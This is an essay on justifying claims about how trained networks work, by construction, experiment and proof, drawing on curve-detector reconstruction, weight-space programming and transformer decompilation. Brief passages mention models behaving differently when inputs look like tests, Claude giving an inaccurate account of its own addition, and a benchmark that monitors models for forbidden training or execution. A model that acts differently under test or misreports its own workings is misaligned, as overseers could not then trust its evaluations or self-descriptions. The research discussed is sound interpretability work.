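# Construction and experimental testing as justification for claims about how AI systems work

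## What is claimed about a trained network, and what could justify it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are many systems that classify images. To train a network, an optimisation procedure runs it on data and corrects the numbers in small steps. The developers therefore do not write the trained network's mechanism, meaning its parts and the steps by which they turn an input into an output, and in most cases they do not know what it is.

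Researchers still make claims about mechanisms, such as that a model adds numbers in a certain way, and developers would like to argue that a system is safe to release because of what goes on inside it. Much of the work behind such claims is in mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' internal computations, usually by changing them and observing the effect. People disagree about what would justify these claims. The candidates are building or rebuilding the mechanism, testing a proposed account of it by experiment, and proving something about the network from its adjustable numbers.

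### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A toy case shows what they do. Suppose a network takes a number x and should return its absolute value, that is, the number without its minus sign. Two internal units are enough:

|x| = σ(x) + σ(−x)

Here σ is a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the multipliers, which are 1 and −1 going into the two units and 1 and 1 coming out. They stay the same for every input. The activations are the units' values for a particular input, so for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. A large language model consists mostly of the same kinds of operations, with billions of weights in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of activations for every word position, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the list, which then goes to the next layer.

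Training starts from more or less random weights. The training procedure, called gradient descent, runs the network on an example and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes, and moves on to more examples.

Programmers decide a good deal before training. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list these choices: the number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect, the function σ, the loss, and the learning algorithm with its settings. Nobody can read from these choices how the finished network will add two numbers or detect a curve in a photograph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that people specify how models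 learn but not what they learn. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process to obtain a capability, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the underlying mechanism.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

An ordinary program has an author, and the computer scientist Peter Naur held in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a programmer who understands a program "can explain why each part of the program is what it is". He held that this understanding goes beyond anything in the program text or its documentation. In one of his examples, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and group B had to extend it. Group B had the annotated text, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group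 A. Yet in several major cases, group B proposed patches that ignored facilities discussed at length in the documentation. Group A saw the mistake at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Some ten years later, after other programmers had modified group B's compiler without group A's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

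A trained network is in a worse position than group B's compiler. It has a complete text, the weights, and there is no group A to telephone. (Some old software has also outlived everyone who understood it. But somebody once chose its parts for a purpose, and traces of the purpose usually survive in names, comments and layout.)

It is puzzling that anything about a trained network remains unexplained, since whoever holds the weights can compute the output for any input, read every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment with identical results. No biologist has that kind of access to a cell. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains what is missing using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. At the level of implementation, a network is a series of matrix multiplications and simple functions,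 and there is essentially nothing left to learn about these. At the level of the algorithm, we want to know what the activations stand for and what procedure the multiplications carry out, and knowing the weights is not enough to answer either question.

The answer can be surprising even for small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network, built like a language model, that other researchers had trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers by waves, and the researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

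Many units in a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, so labelling each unit by what it responds to often gives wrong or useless labels. Asking the model how it works can also give a wrong answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes a rough size for the sum while another determines the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

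### Features, circuits and interventions

Single units make poor building blocks, so researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations, often spread over many units, that correlates with a recognisable concept and affects what the network does with that concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs, made by removing a part, damping it, or replacing its value with the one it had on another input.

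Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example with all three in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, which completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have stored the whole answer because a similar sentence occurred in the training data.

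The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in, with 30 million features, for part of the network and traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas influenced features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", influenced features that promote the word "Austin". Because this circuit was in the stand-in, they then checked it in the original model. When they damped the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they damped the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

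That is good evidence that an intermediate "Texas" step matters to the answer, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step path exists alongside a shortcut, and that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about trained networks differ in what would have to be true for them to hold, and the wording often hides the difference.

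The claim "a network could name the capital by first finding the state" is about possibility, so one working example establishes it. If somebody sets a network's weights by hand so that it looks up the state and then the capital, the claim is true, regardless of how Claude or any other network works. Similarly, the formula for |x| above shows that two units can compute an absolute value.

"This network names the capital by first finding the state." Now the claim is about the mechanism of a particular trained network, and it needs evidence from that network. Its outputs will not suffice, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. The absolute value has another formula:

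|x| = 2σ(x) − x

A network built on this one has a single unit and a direct connection from input to output. The two networks give the same output for every input, but intervening on a unit can make their outputs differ. At x = 3, setting the unit σ(x) to zero makes the first network return 0 and the second return −3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's.

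An intervention may work without establishing the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the example of refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not follow that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist when users invent new ways round the model's safeguards. Establishing the mechanism also requires identification, which means ruling out rival mechanisms that would pass the same test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, complain that papers tend to report a good score on some measure and skip this step.

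Readers also tend to interpret a claim about a mechanism more broadly than the experiment supports. The Dallas result concerns one prompt and a few variants of it, so it is much narrower than the claim that Claude answers geography questions in two steps.

The claim "On questions of this form about towns in the United States, this network is wrong at most 3 per cent of the time" is a bound on error. It does not describe a mechanism, so it can be true and well supported even when nobody knows how the network works. Justifying it requires an account of every input in the stated set. If the set is small, one can run the network on all of it. Usually the set is too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, for example, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts just ten pieces long. A random sample gives an estimate of the error rate for inputs drawn in the same way, with a margin and some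 chance of being wrong, but it provides little information about the worst case.

We can't infer a network's accuracy from its mechanism either. A network might identify the state first every time and still get the state wrong for half the small towns.

A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause a stated harm under stated conditions, such as "This assistant, with these tools and open to the public, will not send customers' records to outsiders." Someone has to define the harm and the conditions. The system includes the software, permissions and people around the network, so facts about the weights cannot cover all of it. The claim also applies to inputs that nobody has listed. Barez and colleagues point out that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A model may also respond differently when the input looks like a test,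 and if its developers keep updating the weights after release, the test results describe an earlier network.

Kästner and Crook give a milder example involving CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. An airport that wanted to scan bags for weapons could not have learned of it from a low error rate on ordinary photographs, even if that rate was accurate.

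### Three routes to a justification

*Construction* means making a system, or part of one, whose workings are known because its maker specified them. The idea that people know best what they have made has a long history in philosophy, where it is called maker's knowledge. One can construct a network from scratch, or reconstruct an existing one by deriving from it a program or smaller network that is meant to work in the same way. In a well-known case described by Kästner and Crook, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They identified a group of units across its first five layers, with around 50,000 weights, that together detect curves. They concluded that the network builds lines and early curves from simpler edge detectors, then combines these into curves. One of the team then wrote a curve detector on this plan, setting its weights by hand, and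 found that it responded very similarly to the original on the same images.

To test a claim experimentally, researchers treat a proposed mechanism as a hypothesis, derive a prediction from it, and check the prediction, mostly by intervention. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual sequence: decompose the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and go back to an earlier step if it fails. The California swap was such a test. If the answer depends on an intermediate state, replacing that state with another should change the capital the model gives, and the researchers could predict the new capital before running the model. Most researchers study networks as naturalists study a complex organism, by observation, conjecture and refutation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this strange, since a network is a mathematical object and one might expect people to prove theorems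 about it.

The remaining way to justify a claim about a trained network is to prove it. The network is a fixed function, so one can try to prove from its weights that a statement holds for every input in a given set. Running the network on every input in the set is one such proof, but it is long, and for most networks it is impossible to carry out. An explanation of the mechanism may allow a shorter proof, called a compact proof. For example, nobody can run the first absolute-value network on every number, but one of its units handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, so the proof needs only two cases. If x is zero or more, the units output x and 0, which add up to x. If x is below zero, they output 0 and −x, which add up to −x. The network's output is therefore exactly |x| for every number.

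## The case for knowing a mechanism by building it

Giambattista Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher, gave maker's knowledge its best-known form in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710). He held that the true and the made are interchangeable. To know a thing fully is to know how it is put together, and only its maker knows that. He thought geometry fit this account well, because people invent points and lines and construct figures from them, so they can prove results about the figures. But God made nature, so in his view physicists come closest to a maker's knowledge of it when they produce, by experiment, something similar to what nature produces.

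A trained network falls between the two. It looks like geometry because developers create it and it consists of arithmetic. But they do not put its mechanism together, so under Vico's principle they have no special knowledge of it. Anyone who wants that knowledge can reconstruct the trained network, which is imitation in Vico's sense. Or they can write a network themselves, without training, and know its mechanism much as a geometer knows a triangle.

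When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on his blackboard. Taken literally, it means that creating something is necessary for understanding it, but not that it is sufficient. An engineer can train a language model without knowing how it adds numbers. The maxim has more force if "create" means working out every step from the beginning. Someone can say that a network "combines edges into curves" without specifying which edges, in which positions and with what strengths, but to set the network's weights by hand, they have to choose a number for each one.

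The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg added an argument about difficulty in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of imaginary toy machines. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the right speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates. An observer who saw only the movements might think the first vehicle was afraid and the second was aggressive.

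Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention" is that inventing a machine that does something is easier than working out from outside how a given machine does it, and that people who try the latter tend to overestimate the machine's complexity. He also saw that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with the two absolute-value networks, so one has to look inside the machine to tell which it uses. We can look inside a trained network, but its thousands of unlabelled weights are not much easier to interpret than the movements of a vehicle. The law still suggests inventing a candidate mechanism, which is the easier part, and comparing it with the original.

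### Rebuilding the curve detectors

The standard example of such an imitation involves the curve detectors of InceptionV1, the image classifier described earlier. Although InceptionV1 was trained only to name what was in a photograph, ten units in its layer 3b respond to curves, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set out to recover the algorithm behind these detectors and reimplement it from scratch.

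The team first had to establish what these units do, and reported that work in a companion article, *Curve Detectors*. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them, and his labels agreed well with its activations. The researchers then drew artificial curves, varied their radius and orientation, and recorded the responses. Each unit responded to a wide range of radii but only to certain orientations. Brightness, colour and texture made little difference.

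The researchers then examined the weights. Before the function σ is applied, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, so the weights show what excites the unit and what inhibits it. InceptionV1 is also convolutional, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The connection from one unit to another is therefore a map with one weight for each relative position. Once the researchers knew what the lower units detected, they could interpret these maps. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around the arc are negative or close to zero. The later unit thus responds to short pieces of curve that each follow the tangent of a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it.

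Working back towards the image in this way gives a chain of five layers. The first contains simple edge filters. By the third there are small curve detectors, some of which respond to several concentric curves at once, which probably explains why later detectors tolerate different radii. Layer 3a has larger curve detectors that also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. These faulty responses, called echoes, are gone in layer 3b.

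Chris Olah, one of the authors, then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of artificial units across five layers. He did this without looking at the original network, although he had studied it at length beforehand. If he had copied the weights, the two sets of units would have matched whether or not he understood the original. The team measured how both sets of curve detectors responded to artificial curves, and the handmade units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

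The match had limits. The handmade detectors were not robust to changes in colour and texture, whereas the natural ones are. The comparison used simple drawings, so it is weak evidence about photographs, where those properties matter most. The natural units also have quirks that a plan of the main algorithm need not include. They have a mild preference for small lines perpendicular to the curve, and a barely visible change in a drawing can shift their activation by several standard deviations.

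Clear curves also do not account for everything the natural units respond to. For the unit that Cammarata studied most closely, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total response to real images, weighting each level of activation by its size and frequency. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. A sceptic could reply that the rebuilt units reproduce the part of the job that the researchers already understood. That is a fair objection to calling the account complete, but it weakens less the narrower claim that a person with a plan wrote five layers of weights and obtained units tuned much like trained ones.

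### Networks written from nothing

Setting weights by hand is slow, and until 2026 few people did it beyond small examples, although compilers such as Tracr could translate short programs into weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They reported that a general-purpose language model could write another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. They called this weight-space programming.

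In their best-known experiment the writer was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, and the task was a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. Astra received a description of the game with its source code. It had to produce a complete network in a single reply, with no means of running code or trying the network out. The network has 600 inputs (a 10 × 10 board with six kinds of object), two layers of 32 units and six outputs, one for each action. Counting one additive constant for each unit, that gives

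(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486

weights. Astra's network scored 517.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) replicated the result in three days at the Alan Turing Institute, obtaining Breakout scores of 514, 550 and 307, as described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. On a second game, Asterix, Astra's networks averaged 66 against the original 53. On a third, Seaquest, they reached only about half of the original 53.

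To check whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network, the Turing group asked it for networks for two versions of the game that existed nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 on their own versions, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but it often used up its output allowance on reasoning before it wrote any weights.

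Another worry is that a model given more freedom might find good weights by trial and error. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) guards against this with software that monitors the model's arithmetic and flags any attempt to train the network or run it without permission. On six tasks of writing weights from zero, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.86 and Opus 5.5 reached 0.83, while a weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 0. The scores are rough because each task had only one or two runs, but the strongest models can evidently write good weights without trial and error.

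Somebody can state the design of the Breakout network unit by unit, which is what matters for maker's knowledge. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of these track which way the ball is moving. The other four compute which column it is heading for, allowing for rebounds off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there. The weights into the second layer run into the hundreds, up to 1,000, so a small difference in input switches a unit fully on or off. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. By comparison, Goworek and colleagues looked at a network trained on a game in the usual way and found that nearly all its weights were in use, with a median size of 0.08.

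### Whose knowledge is it?

Here the maker is Astra, a language model whose reasoning is hidden from its users, which is a complication Vico did not have to consider. People have to rely on the description Astra supplied with the weights. Such a description needs checking, since Claude misdescribed its own method of addition in the earlier example. Goworek and colleagues checked it by having two models independently translate the weights back into a program, and both translations agreed with Astra's description.

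*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reports a more direct check. Lehmann used 20 families of unpublished puzzle-like games, so the writers could not have seen solutions. He gave each writer a game's source code with some levels removed, then tested its network on the missing levels. For five successful networks, he wrote down what should happen if he disabled the parts that the writer had named, and then disabled them. Of 17 predictions, 14 held, and the other three each missed on one measure. In one maze game, the writer had labelled certain channels a flood fill, a procedure that spreads outwards from a starting point to find which squares are reachable. Setting those channels to zero cut the success rate from 97 per cent to 0.

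That is a good record, and few trained networks allow predictions of this kind from a description alone. It also means the human reader's confidence rests partly on experiment, even for a constructed network. The maker's account supplies unusually specific hypotheses for the experiments to test.

Construction can make individual answers traceable too. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to build systems that answer four-option school science questions. Given a free choice of design, all three built a table of written facts. Suppose row i of the table lists the concepts in one sentence as kᵢ, while q lists the concepts in the question and o those that an answer option adds. The main part of the option's score is then

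score = the largest value, over all rows i, of (kᵢ · q)(kᵢ · o)

where the dot measures overlap. An option does well if a single fact overlaps with both the question and the option. Asked which adaptation helps a bird fly, one of these systems chose hollow bones, and the choice traces to a written sentence about hollow bones making birds light. Deleting one line and rebuilding the system changed only about one answer among 3,530 test questions.

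But the best written table answered only 54.4 per cent of the questions correctly, while a small language model trained on large amounts of text and then on questions of this kind reached 82.1 per cent.

### What the writers could not write

Takehi and colleagues compared Astra's score of 517 at Breakout with the 25 scored by a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a network plays the game and the procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. This comparison overstates Astra's advantage. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the PPO settings were poor, since other researchers report a score of about 679 on the same game with a tuned version. The set-ups may differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they undermine any claim that writing a network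 works better than training one at Breakout.

When the Turing group asked Astra for a Python program instead of weights, the program also beat the written networks, scoring 696 against the three networks' average of 457. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 could already write a Breakout program that scored 580, but the network it wrote scored only 31. Models learned to devise the strategy before they could express it in weights, which suggests that writing a network is largely translating a program the writer already has.

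Goworek and colleagues tested that reading on handwritten digit recognition, a task for which no neat program exists. Astra again had one reply and no tools, and it saw none of the images. It designed a first layer that detects strokes, the insides of loops, and ink in certain regions, and a second layer that matches these against several drawn forms of each digit. Its three networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit, which takes a few lines of code, gives 82.0 per cent, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7 per cent. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

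A score near 50 per cent is well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so Astra did turn some loose knowledge of digits into weights. But people train networks mainly for tasks like this one, where nobody can write down the rules. A construction contains only what its maker can specify. If the useful part of a trained network is what nobody knew how to specify, someone must first learn that part from the trained network, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves, before anyone can build it.

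Written networks also differ systematically from trained ones. When Lehmann let the writers design their own architectures, the four strongest networks solved between 68 and 90 per cent of episodes on the unseen levels. In these networks, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. He calls them "programs in network form". The rules of his experiment encouraged this by forbidding fitting and search.

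He found the same signature in Singh and colleagues' *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026). They had a coding agent write transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and required every edit to be interpretable. In 21 of their models for language tasks, about 99 per cent of the weights were zero.

### Training a written network further

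One hope for written networks was that a person could build in a mechanism and training could then improve it. The result might be a well-trained network whose main parts someone still understood.

Lehmann tried this with PPO on six of his game families, using a fixed architecture whose 57,289 weights the writers had filled in. The written networks solved 50 per cent of episodes on unseen levels before the extra training and 1 per cent after it. Most of the loss had happened by the first checkpoint. Gentler procedures did less harm, but even the best left success at no more than 25 per cent.

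The main cause of the collapse was the fragility of the weights. Lehmann added random noise to the weights and measured its size relative to the typical weight in the same group. Noise of one part in ten million cut success from 51 to 31 per cent, and one part in ten thousand cut it to 5 per cent. By its first checkpoint, PPO had moved the weights by about one part in ten thousand overall. A random change of the same size did as much damage, so the collapse doesn't show that the game's rewards pushed the weights in a bad direction.

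Two of the writers could, on request, produce weights that tolerated roughly ten thousand times more noise. But PPO's first update to these weights was 10 to 100 times larger, and it still removed most of their success.

Training also failed to find the written solutions when it started from the architectures Astra had designed for itself. Lehmann replaced Astra's weights with standard starting values and trained the networks. They solved 1 per cent of episodes on unseen levels, compared with 89 per cent with Astra's weights. In many of the networks, a small change to almost any weight did not change the output, so gradient descent had no gradient to follow.

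The evidence for these results is limited. The PPO experiment rests mainly on three or four families in which the written networks worked at all, and the games give a reward only for completing a level. Training written networks with PPO might work better on tasks with more frequent rewards. Still, nobody can assume that training will preserve a mechanism built into a network, or that it would have produced that mechanism on its own.

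Lehmann also trained the fixed architecture on all the levels, including those he had hidden from the writers, and it solved 90 per cent of episodes on those hidden levels. When he swapped the colours on the screen, its success rate fell to 26 per cent. Astra's written networks, with the same architecture, lost essentially nothing under the same change. A trained network and a written one can therefore have the same parts and connections and both play the game, yet work so differently that a change of colour harms one far more than the other.

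### What a working construction establishes

A working construction shows that its mechanism is possible and proves that it is sufficient for the task, up to the level of performance the construction reaches. Astra's Breakout network shows that six first-layer units, with no attention to the bricks, are enough to score about 500. Olah's handmade units show that his plan can produce detectors that are sensitive to orientation and tolerate different radii.

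We can say more about the constructed network itself, because its maker's plan describes how it is meant to work, and tests like Lehmann's can check whether it does.

Defenders of reconstruction go further and argue that a plan describes how a trained network works if a researcher works it out from that network, builds a new network from it without copying the weights, and finds that the two respond alike. The argument has some force for the curve detectors, because the researchers took their plan from the weights and didn't guess it from the outputs. Their handmade units also had to match graded responses over many combinations of radius and orientation, which a badly mistaken plan would be unlikely to do by luck. But whether the match shows that the trained network follows the plan depends on how many other plans would also have reproduced the responses, and building one successful copy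 leaves that number unknown.

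## Translating trained weights back into a readable program

When Astra wrote its Breakout network, it could use any plan that worked, so the result is evidence only about that network. Deriving a program from an existing network's weights allows less freedom. The program has to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes, and its steps should correspond to steps in the network. If the derivation succeeds, we learn about the existing network as well as the task.

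Goworek and colleagues had models *decompile* several written networks, turning the weights back into readable code. Two of these networks played Breakout very badly, with scores of 14 and 1, and the programs still chose the same move as the networks in every state the researchers tried. A program written only from knowledge of Breakout's rules would be unlikely to make exactly the same bad moves.

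### Decompiling a written network

Astra's own Breakout network was the harder and more interesting case, because it plays well. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra worked on it separately, each with the network's weights and architecture and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights in Python, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or any of its layers, or to simulate the game. They therefore had to work out the strategy from the weights instead of fitting a program to observed moves. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

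Both programs chose the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9, the same as the network. Nothing enforced the ban on running the network, but another agent later checked that the two models had respected it. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the test without telling the models anything about the game, the programs still reproduced the network's outputs, and Opus worked out which inputs were the ball, its trail and the paddle.

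Some of this success is due to the kind of network. Astra's large weights make each second-layer unit an on/off switch, so "if" statements can describe it exactly, even for boards that could never occur in play. Opus 5.5 had written a Breakout network with smaller weights, and an exact translation of that network into rules holds only for boards that can occur. Both networks began as a plan that somebody could state, but a network produced by gradient descent may contain no such plan.

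### Reading networks that training produced

The same researchers gave Astra the weights of game-playing networks trained in the ordinary way and asked what each network was for. This time Astra had no tools. Astra and Opus 5.5 both named the right game every time on the four games from the original MIT experiment. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models had been getting information from the weights.

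Most of that information is in the first layer, where each weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on a square, training never adjusts the corresponding weights, so they stay small. The large weights therefore show where objects appear. For example, a person who plots them as a heatmap can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

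To test whether Astra could read more than a map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the action that otherwise does nothing. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the descent, the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but it missed that the ship was firing the hazards and called the game Frogger. In the third game, "up" and "down" fire at targets. Astra inferred this in one of three attempts, with 64 per cent confidence.

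The contrast with the 49,189 matching states reflects the tools as well as the networks, because the decompilers had Python and the readers did not. It is also doubtful that the network represented everything Astra missed. A network that steers an asteroid has to avoid bullets, but it may not need to represent who fired them. Astra also misread the whacking action, which is a fairer test because the network has to select it at the right moment.

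### A transformer designed for translation

One response is to train a network whose parts are easier to translate, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did with a modified transformer in *Weights to Code*.

In an ordinary transformer, *attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head scores the positions so far and takes a weighted average of their information. Between the attention layers, small networks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their results to the same list of activations, where many quantities overlap.

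In the Discrete Transformer, each component writes a single number to its own location, and later components don't overwrite it. A head can only copy one number from one position, and an MLP usually reads two numbers and returns one. Early in training, each component reads a blend of all possible sources. A temperature setting then falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually restricts each component to particular sources.

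Zhang and colleagues then extract a program from the trained network.

- They record where each head looks and test two hypotheses about it. The head may always look a fixed number of positions back, or it may look for the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
- They record each MLP's inputs and outputs and give them to PySR, software that searches for a short formula fitting the data.
- They start from the network's output, discard numbers that contribute very little to it, and trace the rest back to the input, substituting the rule or formula for each component on the way.

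One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. Calling the current bit a and the previous bit b, the simplified program is

y = a + b − 2ab

which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The code before simplification is messier. Two heads both fetch the previous bit, and an MLP computes roughly 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61. The output layer then multiplies this by −0.56 and adds small multiples of the bits. Multiplied out, the pieces do give the tidy formula, apart from rounding. But no step in the network adds the bits and subtracts twice their product, so the tidy version is a better description of what the network computes than of how it does so.

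The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, accuracy was 0.99 for adding binary numbers, 0.98 for checking brackets, 0.67 for a task called "div_3", and 0.02 for a physics task called "magnetic". On five further tasks with continuous values, the errors were small. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules PySR cannot express with its standard operators, such as recognising palindromes, so these rates apply to problems that suit the method. Accuracy here measures how well a program solves its task, so a low figure could mean either that the extraction failed or that the network had never learned the task.

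There is some evidence that the procedure follows the network and doesn't just find a natural program for the task. For the larger of two numbers, it normally extracted

max(a, b) = b + σ(a − b)

where σ, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. When the researchers trained a version with no MLPs, the network learned to point a head at the larger number and copy it, and the extracted program changed accordingly. This was an easy check, because without MLPs the network had few other ways to do the task, but it is the right kind of check.

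### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Few people will use a transformer with such restrictions if an ordinary one works better. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, therefore began with small transformers of the same standard design as GPT-2, an early language model, and trained them in the usual way. RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. In the team's dialect, "select" scores pairs of positions and "aggregate" collects values according to the scores:

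result(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · value(j), where wᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ)

The sums run over all positions up to i. If all the scores are zero, the result is a plain average. Other operations transform the values at each position and turn them into predictions.

The first stage rewrites the whole network as a RASP program. Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that a fixed rescaling can do the same job as layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position by an amount that depends on how spread out they are.

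The rewritten program has separate lines for every route that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 lines with four. The four-layer program is exact and every line is derived from the weights, but it is too long to serve as an explanation.

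The second stage shortens the program. A pruning procedure replaces inputs to each operation with constants and compares the outputs with the original network's, searching for a small set of inputs that keeps the outputs nearly unchanged. Further steps try to replace learned functions and tables of weights with simple ready-made ones, such as "select the positions where the symbols are equal". Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the original network at every relevant position on at least 90 per cent of test inputs, and they choose the shortest program that passes. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and favour the most common one.

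Each of these removals and replacements is an intervention. The candidate lines all come from the weights, but which ones stay depends on an experiment on a sample of inputs. So the method is partly experimental, and the guarantee from the first stage does not cover the short program that people read. Zhang and colleagues intervene less. They identify heads and MLPs by observing them, without changing their values.

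A four-line program shows what the result looks like. The network reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and says at each point which symbols may come next. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
1. shares  = aggregate(all positions so far, symbol)
2. scores  = f(shares)
3. output  = project(scores, unchanged)
4. allowed = sigmoid(output)
```

Line 1 takes a plain average, which gives the share of each symbol in the string so far. Line 2 compares the shares. An opening bracket may follow if fewer than four brackets are open, a closing bracket may follow if at least one is open, and the string may end if none are open. Lines 3 and 4 pass on the scores and turn each into a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed).

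The comparison needs the number of open brackets, but an average gives only each symbol's share of the total. The network recovers the number by using the marker that begins every string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is what a single symbol contributes. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the opening brackets have a share of 2/4, the closing bracket 1/4, and the marker 1/4. The difference between the bracket shares is 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open.

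Recovering this program from a trained network is impressive, but f in line 2 is still a learned function, so a small part of the network remains in the program. The rules about open brackets are the researchers' interpretation of how f behaves, which they illustrate with 11 sample inputs.

### Where decompilation failed

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs up to about 50 symbols long and tested them on inputs up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, because a real algorithm should not depend on input length.

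| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not work on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

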